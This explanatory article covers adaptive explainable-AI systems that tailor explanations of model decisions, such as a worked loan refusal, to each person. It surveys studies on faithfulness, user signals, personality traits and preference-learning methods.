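# Explanation systems that learn what each person prefers: how they work and how they can mislead

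## What an adaptive explanation system is, and whom it explains to

An adaptive explanation system tailors its explanations to each person, using what it has learned about them. It belongs to explainable AI, the research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI models. Most of those methods explain a given output the same way to everyone. An adaptive system might give a newcomer two sentences and an expert a table of figures, and might later drop the table if the expert never opens it.

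*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of an AI decision roughly as an account of how or why a system arrived at a particular output from a particular input. The paper also notes that models such as deep neural networks are too complex for people to read directly, so a second program usually generates the explanation after the model has produced its output. The explanation can therefore be wrong about the model, and it can vary from person to person even when the model stays the same.

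### One refusal, many explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. This invented model is far simpler than a real one, so that readers can check every explanation by hand. It gives an applicant two points for each €100 of monthly income, subtracts four for each €100 of monthly debt payments, and adds one for each full month since the last missed payment, up to 24. It approves applications that reach 45 points. Ruth earns €2,400 a month, pays €500 a month on existing debts and missed a payment nine months ago. Her score is 48 − 20 + 9 = 37, so the model refuses the loan.

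Explanations of such a refusal come in five main forms.

| Form | Ruth's refusal in that form |
|---|---|
| Feature importance (how much each input contributed) | Compared with the average applicant, Ruth lost 12 points on income, 11 on the missed payment and 4 on debt payments. |
| Rule (a condition that guarantees the outcome) | The model refuses anyone who earns under €2,500, pays €400 or more on debts and missed a payment in the past 12 months. |
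| Counterfactual (a change that would reverse the outcome) | With debt payments of €300 instead of €500, Ruth would have got the loan. |
| Decision tree (a short series of questions) | Income under €2,500? Yes. Debt payments of €400 or more? Yes. Missed payment in the past 12 months? Yes. Refuse. |
| Plain-language account | "Your income was a little low for the debts you already have, and the payment you missed nine months ago still counted against you." |

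Even within one form of explanation, the system must choose whom to compare Ruth with. The importance figures above compare her with the average applicant, who is assumed to earn €3,000, pay €400 on debts and have last missed a payment 20 months ago, which makes 64 points. If she is instead compared with someone who only just qualifies, with €2,500 of income, €400 of debt payments and 11 months since the last missed payment, debt payments account for four of her eight missing points, and income and the missed payment account for two each. Both rankings are correct, though income comes first in the comparison with the average applicant and debt payments come first in this one.

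There is also more than one possible counterfactual. Ruth could cut her debt payments by €200, earn €400 more, or wait eight months without missing a payment, and each change would bring her to exactly 45. These options are not equally useful to her, since she may have no way of getting a raise. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals in general from "actionable recourse", which names a step the person can take. For example, an applicant can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger.

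A system can also choose how long an explanation should be. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. A system can also combine several forms of explanation. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) shows a loan page for a fictional applicant, Mary. The page lists three factors that must all improve and includes a note on which to improve first. One factor is the average age of her accounts, which has to rise from 73 months to 80.

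A decision usually has several correct explanations that differ in content, length and form. A system can pick the one that suits the person without saying anything false, but providers can also exploit this freedom to choose.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly states what produced the model's output. The decision tree is right about Ruth, but if it predicts approval for everyone who earns €2,500 or more, it is wrong about a man with €2,600 of income and €800 of debt payments, who can score at most 44. The tree is faithful as a local explanation, which covers a single decision, but only approximate as a global one, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

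Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person who receives it, given what that person already believes. Suppose Ruth changed jobs in the spring. If the bank told her that her employment was too unstable, she would probably accept that explanation. But the model has no input for employment, so the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Martens and colleagues illustrate unfaithfulness with the same case, in which a lender cites "employment stability" although its model doesn't use it. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. The factor that Mary should improve first is the time since a lender last made an enquiry about her credit, which an applicant could easily take for a mistake.

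The two differ partly because people tend to take an explanation as answering a different question from the one the method answers. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes of default, so a true answer to the first question may be a poor answer to the second.

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation's plausibility should matter. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) consider a system that recommends changing a medication dose and justifies this with scores such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that a practitioner needs to know why the recommendation makes clinical sense, and that plausibility in context should, where appropriate, take priority over exhaustive detail about the algorithm.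 Their fieldwork with six nursing staff and six AI experts supports the claim that this need exists, but it doesn't settle what happens when the clinical reasons given played no part in the computation. The explanation would then hide a mismatch that the practitioner would want to catch, and Meske and colleagues also raise the problem of keeping such explanations faithful.

### What each stakeholder needs

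A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in an AI decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a loan case much like Ruth's to show why people in different roles need different explanation methods.

Ruth, the applicant, wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what she could change. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) separates explanations that educate an applicant from those that help her act, and notes that a comparison with another customer's credit score might help an engineer but is almost useless to an applicant. Ruth may also want to contest the decision. If the missed payment was the bank's error, she needs to know that the model counted it, rather than how to cut her debts.

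When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, allows the consumer to obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, state their own view and request a review. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Górski explains that they apply instead of the more general right to explanation in the EU's AI Act, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

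*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on one of its judgments, describes what an adequate explanation contains under data protection law. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment. The court required a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. It held that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, and suggested that it could be appropriate to give what is in effect a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

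Górski thinks that even a good technical explanation is not enough, because the applicant also needs a legal justification of the decision. Ruth can receive a perfectly chosen counterfactual and still not know why a bank is allowed to count a nine-month-old missed payment against her, and adapting the explanation to her preferences does not supply that justification.

The loan officer instead has to check whether the model's recommendation in this case is sound. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants and what the model recommended for them. An officer also handles many cases, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to read slows the work even when it is excellent.

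The operator, here the bank, is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets how it behaves for its users. The bank's executives want assurance that the model generally relies on sound factors. Arya and colleagues propose giving them a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one closely enough for people to study it instead. The bank also has commercial interests. It would like customers to accept its decisions, and it may not want to reveal its thresholds, as a counterfactual with an exact income figure would.

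An auditor examines the system from outside, for a regulator or under contract, and needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants and whether it complies with the law. Ruth's counterfactual is nearly useless for this. An explanation that changes with each reader is also nearly useless, unless the auditor can see all the versions.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

Suppose the bank shows Ruth one of the five explanations and wants to know whether it was a good one. It could ask her how much she liked it. It could test her understanding, for instance by asking what the model would do if her debt payments fell by €100. The model would still refuse her, at 41 points. Or the bank could look at what she does next and whether that helps her. An explanation that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others.

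The plain-language account is pleasant to read and might well earn the best rating, but it contains no figure Ruth could use to answer the test question. The counterfactual gives her a step that works but omits that eight months of on-time payments would work too, so she can act well on it while understanding little of the model. The rule is exact but gives her no target.

Martens and colleagues warn that users can believe they understand a model's logic when they don't, so asking them whether they understood is not enough. Researchers therefore also test whether people can answer questions or make predictions correctly, and experiments have found that the explanations people like are not always the ones they perform best with. For the loan officer, the decision matters most, and a good explanation helps the officer follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A satisfaction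 score does not distinguish explanations that help people make better decisions from those that persuade them to make one particular choice, two possibilities that Nunes and Jannach (2017) note in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*.

### Adaptable and adaptive systems

A system can fit an explanation to a person in two ways. An adaptable system lets users choose the settings themselves, for example with a switch for "short" or "detailed" or a menu of roles. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM demonstration of this type, in which visitors choose to view a loan case as a data scientist, a loan officer or a bank customer, and each role gets a different explanation method. An adaptive system infers the settings from what it observes.

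Adaptable systems let users see and make the choice themselves, but this relies on users knowing what they need, and someone who has never seen a counterfactual explanation is unlikely to ask for one. Adaptive systems spare users this effort by inferring what they need, but the inferences may be wrong, and users may never notice them. A design can combine the two by inferring a setting and letting the user correct it.

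A system can be interactive without being adaptive. Arya and colleagues call an explanation interactive if people can ask for more detail or another type of explanation until they are satisfied, and static if it does not change in response to their feedback. A system that answers Ruth's follow-up questions without keeping a record of them is interactive, but it knows nothing about her when she returns. Tailoring explanations to groups of people comes closer to adaptation. *ProfileXAI* (2025) presents a framework that selects an explanation method and adjusts detail and style for machine learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. These groups are coarse, since Ruth and a retired mathematics teacher would probably be in the same one.

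MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component, but systems of that generation often explained a result only by listing the chain of rules they had applied. Nunes and Jannach, who reviewed 217 studies found in an August 2016 search, report that non-experts had trouble following these explanations and that they were often used only for debugging. The idea of learning about the individual came from outside explainable AI. Techniques for learning a person's tastes from ratings and purchases came from recommender systems, which suggest products or films. The practice of estimating what a student knows and choosing the next exercise or hint to match came from tutoring software. Both fields took a common vocabulary from user modelling, the study of how software can build and use a record of a person.

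Adaptive explanation is a young field. *Adaptive XAI* (Turchi, Malizia and colleagues, 2025) introduces only the second edition of a workshop on the subject, which had 13 submissions. The paper lists work still to be done, including keeping explanations written by language models faithful and agreeing on standard ways to measure users' trust and understanding.

### The loop

Adaptive explanation systems have quite different parts, but they follow a common cycle. The loan officer is the clearest example because she uses the system every day.

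1. Observe. The system records what the officer does. She opens the comparison with similar applicants in nearly every case and closes the importance chart within seconds.
2. Update the profile. The profile is the stored record of what the system believes about one person, such as expertise, goals and liked formats. The system now raises its estimate that this officer prefers comparisons.
3. Choose or write. For Ruth's file, the system either selects from explanations that other methods have produced or has a language model write a new one to suit the profile.
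4. Deliver. The officer sees three similar applicants at the top of the screen, with the importance chart behind a link.
5. Collect feedback. She clicks a thumbs-up, asks a follow-up question, or simply accepts the recommendation and opens the next file. Each of these becomes an observation for the next round.

The loop does not change the lending model, so Ruth has 37 points whatever kind of explanation the officer prefers. None of the five steps checks whether the explanation is faithful or whether the officer understood it, so a designer who wants those checks has to add them. Without them, the system adjusts to whatever feedback it collects, and a thumbs-up is much easier to collect than proof of a sound decision. The officer may go through the loop thirty times in a day and Ruth perhaps twice in her life, so the system will have far more evidence about the officer than about Ruth, whose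 loan is at stake.

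## What the system observes about a person

The loan officer gives the system two kinds of evidence. When she deliberately tells it something, by picking "detailed" from a menu or clicking a thumbs-up, researchers call this an explicit signal. When she opens one chart and ignores another in the course of her work, the record of those actions is an implicit signal. In *Personalized XAI (Explainable AI)*, Conati lists interface actions, speech, facial expressions, eye movements and physiological measurements as possible inputs, from which a system might infer a person's goals, knowledge, emotions, personality and preferences. Errors enter during this inference. For example, the system can record that the officer closed the importance chart after four seconds, but it can only guess that she dislikes importance charts.

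### Settings that people choose

The most direct way to learn what someone wants is to ask. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) did this for a robot that crosses a map divided into squares. Users chose four settings from drop-down lists: the robot's objective (such as the shortest or the safest route), the part of the route to explain, the amount of detail, and the vocabulary. One combination produces five sentences such as "The robot moves east in grid 12", while another produces three that mention only the start, a landmark and the destination.

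In an online study with 88 participants, each personalised explanation appeared beside a basic one that only stated the robot's move. Participants were more satisfied with the personalised explanations but rated their understanding of both about the same. At the end, 92% said they preferred the personalised kind overall, but participants picked it only 57% of the time when choosing map by map. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked having control over the explanation. The personalised explanations also gave a reason for the move ("because it leads to the shortest route") and the basic ones did not, which favoured the personalised version for a reason unrelated to personalisation.

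Stated settings can quickly go out of date. Of the 88 participants, 53 changed theirs at least once during the study. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines software agents modelled with beliefs, desires and intentions. Its participants preferred contrastive explanations (why the agent did one thing rather than another) in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that people favoured more concise explanations under time pressure and longer ones when they had no time limit. An officer who selects "detailed" on a quiet morning may want shorter explanations when twenty files are waiting, so the system should not treat her setting as permanent.

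A settings menu can also mix settings that change the explanation with settings that change the decision. In the robot system, a new vocabulary changes only the wording, but a new objective changes the route, so the system asks the user to confirm that they meant to change the route.

### Ratings and rankings

A rating takes a second to give and records how a person felt about one explanation, but it may reveal little about whether the explanation helped. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who received actionable explanations, people who received "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, and people who received none. In the test phase, the actionable group made the smallest average error per selection, 2.52, against 2.87 with no explanation and 3.05 with placebic ones. Yet satisfaction with the practice phase did not differ significantly between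 the groups. A system that learned from those satisfaction scores would have had little basis for favouring the actionable explanations.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a study in which people who are easily satisfied in general were more satisfied with the explanations. Four stars from one officer may therefore be weaker evidence of a good explanation than three stars from another.

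A ranking avoids this problem, because a generous judge and a severe one can put the same two explanations in the same order. Learning methods can combine many such choices into a score for each explanation. But the person has to read at least two explanations, and the one they prefer may still be poor. The wording of the question also matters. In the robot study, the gap between 57% and 92% came from asking the same people about single maps and then about the explanations overall.

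### Clicks, reading time and questions

Recording behaviour takes no extra effort from the person, so a system can collect much more of it. Schröppel and Förster (2024), in *Exploring XAI Users' Needs*, feed each user's interactions into a contextual bandit, a learning method that tries out options and increasingly chooses those that have worked in similar circumstances. The bandit adjusts the settings of the explanation method for that user. Their user study on image classification suggested that these explanations were more effective than a single version designed for all users.

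The same behaviour can have several causes, however. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied students using a tutoring program that gives hints. The program's original version explains a hint only if the student presses a button, and nine of the 16 students who used this version never pressed it. When asked why, four said they had seen no need for an explanation, three had not noticed the button, and two had wanted to concentrate on the problem. All nine look the same in the click log. Layout also influences clicks. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same program, found that students opened pages less often the deeper the pages were in the menus, and that nobody opened the deepest one.

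Reading time is just as ambiguous. Across all the students in the later study, Bahel and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.5) between time spent looking at explanations and learning. But two students who spent exceptionally long, 171 and 227 seconds per hint, learned very little and may have been stuck. Students may also close an explanation quickly because they are bored or because they already know what it says. A new version of the program asked students who closed an explanation within 27 seconds whether they wanted to leave. Seven dismissed the message, but four of them had already spent more than 27 seconds on earlier explanations, parts of which stayed the same from hint to hint.

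A question is more informative than a click because it states what the person wants to know. If Ruth asks how long the missed payment will count against her, the system learns that its explanation left this out and that she is considering waiting. *ReLay* (2026) compared plain-language summaries written by experts with summaries that a language model tailored using the reader's questions. Readers understood the tailored summaries better on average and rated them higher on all nine aspects of quality. The summaries also differed in who wrote them and in whether the reader could interact, so the questions may not explain all of the gains. The gains did not vary systematically with the readers' demographic characteristics, health or familiarity with the topic.

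But people can only ask about things they know of. An applicant who has no idea that the model counts missed payments will not ask how long they count. Silence also doesn't mean that everything is clear. Conati and colleagues put a button labelled "I would have liked to know more" on every page of their explanations, and only one student used it. A question can also be an objection. An officer who asks why the model didn't account for Ruth's upcoming raise may understand the model well, and a system that treated the question as a sign of confusion would start giving the officer overly simple explanations.

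### Personality and ability as signals

A system collects clicks and questions one at a time, but personality traits are supposed to stay the same for years. If traits determined which explanations suit a person, a system could measure them once and use the results everywhere. The tutoring program is the best-known test of this idea.

The program teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which a solver must assign values without breaking a set of rules, as in timetabling. It tracks how a student uses its tools, predicts whether the student is learning effectively, and gives a hint if not. Conati and colleagues added up to six pages explaining why the student had received a hint and how the program chose it. They recruited 72 students and measured eleven characteristics, including the five standard personality dimensions, reading proficiency, and Need for Cognition, a person's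 inclination towards effortful thinking. The program gave no hints to the 25 students it predicted were learning effectively, which left 30 who could open explanations and 17 who could not. Six of the 30 never opened one, so the main comparison was between the 24 who did and the 17 who could not.

The explanations had no significant effect on learning overall. Students who read them achieved 49% of the improvement still open to them between the test before and the test after, against 45% for the others. They did trust the hints more, find them more helpful, and want them again, which is another case of approval rising without learning. Individual traits gave a more varied picture:

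- Students low in Conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and diligent, tended to learn more with explanations, and students high in it tended to learn more without them.
- Students high in Need for Cognition spent more time looking at the explanations.
- Strong readers found the hints less confusing when explanations came with them, while weaker readers found them more confusing.

The learning result is fragile. The researchers tested the eleven characteristics one at a time and corrected for the number of outcomes, but not for the number of characteristics. Even if none of the eleven mattered, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. The Conscientiousness result passed with a p-value of 0.035, so it needs another study before anyone relies on it.

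For that study, Bahel and colleagues recruited only students who scored below the earlier medians on both Need for Cognition and Conscientiousness, reasoning that such students would benefit from explanations but tend not to open them. Sixteen students used the original version, and 23 used a version that opened the first explanation page along with each hint and showed the message about leaving too early. Three of the 23 received no hints, which left 20 for the analysis.

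Students with the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. They achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% in the other group. They also agreed more strongly that they understood why the program gave them hints in general. The groups did not differ significantly on whether they understood why they had received particular hints. The new version was rated somewhat worse for distraction and confusion, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

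This is good evidence that opening explanations automatically helped these students, though the gain is large for such a small study. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because all the participants had the same combination of traits and we don't know whether other students would have gained as much from the new version. If they would, it would be better to improve the screen for everyone and skip the personality test. The researchers also selected the students and assigned the version themselves, so the program did not personalise anything automatically.

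### The case against traits

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, doubt that fine-grained traits are worth pursuing. They gave 149 people a classifier that labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. The interface highlighted the ten words in each comment that mattered most to the prediction, as estimated by LIME, a widely used explanation method. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. They then rated their own trust and understanding, and took a 12-question test of their actual understanding, scored out of 15.

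The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience of AI and the five personality dimensions were associated with actual understanding, perceived understanding, engagement or trust. Only age and openness to new ideas were associated with actual understanding, both negatively. A model containing age and all five personality dimensions explained about 11% of the variation in actual understanding scores. In that model, being 20 years older was associated with a score about one point lower. None of the characteristics usefully predicted engagement or trust, and they were barely better at predicting perceived understanding. Perceived and actual understanding were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.014).

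Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should first serve large groups such as data scientists, domain experts and auditors. They are cautious about the openness result because their ten-question personality test measures that trait less reliably. Nearly all their participants had little experience with AI, so they could learn little about expertise.

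The two lines of research contradict each other less than they seem to. Nimmo and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of explanation, and a trait that makes no difference to understanding highlighted words might still matter for six pages of text and diagrams. They also did not measure Need for Cognition. But a designer could not tell what to do from an association alone, even a solid one. Older participants scored lower, but they might do so with every kind of explanation, and Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which design would help older people.

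Nimmo and colleagues published their code and data so others could repeat the experiment. Later work on different tasks has mostly not strengthened the case for traits. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, suggests that dividing people into high and low Need for Cognition may not capture differences in their accuracy, mental load or use of the interface. The healthcare review found conflicting results even for professional experience. In one study senior physicians outperformed junior ones, in another residents did better than specialists when neither had explanations, and a third found no significant difference. The evidence is also limited. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a survey of 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems, lists only 11 papers that recorded Need for Cognition and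 eight that analysed its effect.

### Why behaviour on the task may predict more

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) measured inappropriate compliance, meaning how often people accepted the system's advice when it was wrong. Each person's rate stayed stable throughout the study, which indicates a real difference between individuals. But the rate was only marginally correlated with personality and Need for Cognition. The system could have learned who was prone to this error by watching them work, but it would have learned little from a personality questionnaire. According to the paper, its trait measures were noisy because they used only a few questions each, and earlier work had found a significant link with Need for Cognition.

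Using a trait to choose an explanation takes several uncertain steps. The designer infers a general disposition from a few questionnaire answers, infers from that disposition what the person needs in this task, and then guesses which explanation meets that need. Using an officer's record of approving files against the evidence doesn't require these steps. Conati and colleagues point out that a system could infer some traits from users' interactions instead of giving them a questionnaire. But a system with enough interaction data to infer a trait may do better to predict the useful explanation directly from the data.

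Behaviour also gives more current information. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance. The paper proposes using the trust a person reports after one decision to predict whether they will accept the advice on the next. An officer who has just seen the model make an obvious mistake may ignore its next recommendation whatever her personality, and only a recent signal can reflect that.

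### Earlier written answers

In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) instead use what people emphasise when they write about a situation in their own words. They built profiles for 122 participants and used the profiles only to reorder the sentences in an explanation.

Each participant read about four offers: an outdoor activity, a meal-kit service, a mobile-phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Every description gave six details: price, access or travel, what the offer includes, what the experience is like, availability, and conditions of use. Participants then wrote freely about each offer, and a program turned each answer into three kinds of figures.

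1. Selection is whether the person mentioned a topic. The program splits the answer into sentences and gives each a score for how similar it is in meaning to each of the six pieces of information. A topic counts as mentioned if its best score is at least 0.46.
2. Salience is how prominent each mentioned topic is. The program divides a topic's best score by the sum of the best scores of all the mentioned topics. If price scores 0.8, access 0.6 and availability 0.6, their saliences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.
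3. Co-mention is how often two topics occur together. A language model identifies the topics in each sentence. If price and access appear together in two sentences out of five, the pair's value is 0.4.

The program averages these figures over the four answers to produce the profile. To arrange a new explanation, it sorts six ready-made sentences by the salience of their topics. It then takes the pair with the highest co-mention value and moves the later sentence up to follow the earlier one. Someone whose answers focus on price and often link it with travel would read the price first and the travel details next. Moving the later sentence changed the order for only 28 of the 122 people, so the order depended mainly on salience.

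Days or weeks later, the participants read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each person saw four explanations, one for each of four ways of ordering the sentences. The explanation for a given event used the same sentences in every order. After each explanation disappeared from the screen, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a detail and one that required combining facts.

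| Source of the sentence order | Correct answers | Agreed they had understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| The average profile of the other 121 participants | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| A language model given the person's own profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

People understood more when the program used their own profile than under any of the three alternatives, and each difference was statistically reliable. The comparison with another participant's profile is the most informative, because the program followed the same procedure and only whose profile it used changed. Reading time does not explain the difference, as the median time on screen was between 38 and 42 seconds in every condition. Munduku and Negre detected no reliable effect on whether people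 accepted what the program suggested.

The language model did worse even though its input also identified the event. The test used one small model with one prompt, so the result does not show that fixed rules beat language models in general. For one of the four events, the model's order was more accurate than the rule's, with 78.3% correct against 73.4%. The rule gives each person the same order of topics for every event, which is a weakness when the crucial fact concerns a topic that person usually ignores. If Ruth always writes about income and never about payment history, a system using this rule would put the missed payment last.

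A gain of 20 percentage points from reordering six short sentences is surprisingly large, and other researchers need to repeat the experiment. Participants were volunteers recruited mainly through universities and social media. They answered from memory, and the questions were about the event rather than how a recommendation model works. Munduku and Negre did not test an order based on what people say they prefer, or a single order chosen by a skilled editor for everyone, so it is unknown whether using the written answers works better than these simpler options.

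### Starting with no data

A system that depends on a user's history cannot yet adapt to someone new. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and it is most severe for occasional users like Ruth.

The system can collect information first, but this takes effort. In Munduku and Negre's study, 13 of the 135 volunteers who began did not give the four written answers that a profile required. Nimmo and colleagues argue that a questionnaire is worthwhile only if someone will use a system repeatedly, and they note that few explanation systems for lay users are used that way. Recommender systems have used personality to make suggestions when they know little else about a user. This is a doubtful solution for explanations because the results on traits are weak, and storing a personality score also raises privacy concerns.

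The system can also start from data about other people. In the sentence-order experiment, an average profile, the obvious default, did no better than a random stranger's. A profile based on job role is more specific, but *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* warns that people in the same role can differ in expertise, and proposes letting them correct the level the system assumed.

For Ruth, one question about the task may be more useful than any of these. The bank could ask whether she wants to know how to qualify or whether she thinks something in her file is wrong. From her answer, the bank would know whether she needs a counterfactual or a list of the data the model used, and it would not need to know anything else about her.

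## Learning a person's preferences from comparisons and rankings

A system that the loan officer uses every day can ask her to compare or rank a few dozen explanations and derive a formula for her preferences from her answers. It can then use the formula to score explanations she has never seen.

### Utility functions

A utility function scores candidate explanations by how much the system expects a given person to prefer them. The system first describes each explanation with numbers, called features, such as its length or how many similar applicants it shows. Most methods then use an additive function, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

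u(e) = w₁φ₁(e) + w₂φ₂(e) + … + wₙφₙ(e)

Here φ₁(e) is the value of the first feature of explanation e, and w₁ is this person's weight for that feature. The system uses the same features for everyone and stores each person's weights in their profile.

Suppose the officer's weights are 0.8 for each similar applicant shown, 1 for naming a change that would reverse the decision, and −0.2 for each sentence. A four-sentence explanation with three similar applicants scores 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. A two-sentence explanation that names such a change scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the system would show her the similar applicants.

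In an additive function, a feature counts for the same amount whatever else the explanation contains. With these weights, a tenth similar applicant adds as much to the score as the first, though a busy officer is unlikely to value it as much. A designer can add a feature such as "more than five applicants", but has to think of it first, and each extra feature adds another weight to learn.

### From scores to choices

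People do not always choose the option they usually prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by turning a difference in utility into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The scores of the officer's two explanations differ by 1.0, so the model predicts that she will pick the similar applicants 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise this to 88%, and two explanations with equal scores would each be picked 50% of the time. Much of the training of language models on human preferences uses the same model.

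The system estimates the weights from the officer's choices by finding the weights that would have made those choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding five to every score leaves them unchanged. This means we can't tell from the scores whether she likes any of the options, or whether she likes an explanation more than Ruth does.

The model also cannot represent preferences that form a circle. Suppose the officer usually picks a chart over a paragraph because it is quicker to read, the paragraph over similar applicants because it is more complete, and similar applicants over the chart because they are more concrete. No three scores can reproduce these choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the model to such choices gives the closest approximation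 it can represent, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

This makes the result depend on which questions the system asked. If the officer makes each of her three choices two times out of three and sees every pair equally often, the three explanations get equal scores. If she sees the chart and the paragraph together twice as often as the other pairs, the chart gets the highest score. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but in the second the system would treat the chart as her favourite.

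### Weights for loan refusals

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the Bradley-Terry approach with real people, using hypothetical loan refusals. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They divide each change by the range of the feature, so that euros and months become comparable, and add up the results. The researchers also multiplied each change by a personal weight for how hard the person finds it before adding them up.

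To see the difference this makes to Ruth's three options, suppose that incomes vary by up to €4,000, debt payments by up to €1,000 and payment records by up to 24 months. Suppose also that Ruth finds it very hard to get a raise and fairly easy to wait.

| Change | Share of the range | Ruth's weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €400 more | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Cut debt payments by €200 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
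| Wait eight months | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The usual measure would recommend the raise, and Ruth's own weights would recommend waiting.

In the study, 41 people each made 25 choices between two counterfactuals, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices. In a second session, participants saw 15 new refusals, each with a pair of counterfactuals. One counterfactual had the smaller unweighted change, and the other had the smaller change when weighted by that person's model. Participants chose the one with the smaller weighted change 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of their cases.

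Individual weights seem to matter here. In a pilot with 20 other people, the researchers used the same weights for everyone, and participants chose the option those weights favoured only 36% of the time. Weights based on the pilot did little better in the first session of the main study, where most participants agreed with them 40 to 60% of the time. But these comparisons used different pairs of options, and nobody in the second session chose between their own weights and another participant's. Munduku and Negre included such a comparison in their sentence-order experiment.

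The interviews also showed where an additive formula fails. Participants had limits beyond which they rejected a change altogether. One would not consider any option that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. An additive formula cannot represent such a limit, because it lets a large enough advantage elsewhere make up for any drawback. If Ruth needs the money within six months, an option that takes eight months is useless to her, whatever its other advantages.

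Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose discarding options that exceed a person's limits and applying the weights only to the rest. This two-stage model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but they derived it from the same interviews, so it still needs a test on new people. They also point out that users can state their limits, so a system doesn't need to learn them.

### Learning from one short ranking

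A person who ranks ten explanations has in effect made 45 pairwise comparisons. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-step method that uses such a ranking to choose among rules that explain a neural network's output.

1. A data-mining program searches for rules that agree with the network's outputs. In the main experiments it keeps only rules that have no exceptions in the data.
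2. For a new case, the program selects the rules whose conditions the case meets and whose outcome matches the network's.
3. The user ranks a few of these rules.
4. The program finds weights that reproduce the ranking.
5. It uses the weights to score all the selected rules, including those the user never saw, and shows the best ones.

A rule's utility is the sum of the weights of the features it mentions, plus its weighted support and weighted confirmation, minus its weighted complexity. Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and have its outcome. Confirmation is how much more common the rule's conditions are among cases with that outcome than among the others. Complexity is the number of conditions divided by the largest possible number. The weights add up to one and none can be negative, so the formula cannot represent someone who prefers longer rules or dislikes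 seeing a particular feature.

The paper's worked example is a tumour that the network classified as benign. The highest-scoring rule, rule 5, predicts a benign tumour if three measurements from the sample are all low: uniformity of cell size, bare nuclei and normal nucleoli. The text mentions 16 matching rules, but the table and both rankings contain 15. A simulated user, a program that answers in place of a person when researchers test a learning method, ranked ten of the rules.

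Each neighbouring pair in the ranking becomes an inequality. The simulated user put rule 3 first and rule 6 second. Both mention cell shape and bare nuclei, but rule 3 also mentions cell size where rule 6 mentions nucleoli. Rule 3 also has slightly higher support (0.549 against 0.527) and confirmation (0.852 against 0.818). So the weights must satisfy

w(size) − w(nucleoli) + 0.022 w(support) + 0.034 w(confirmation) ≥ ε

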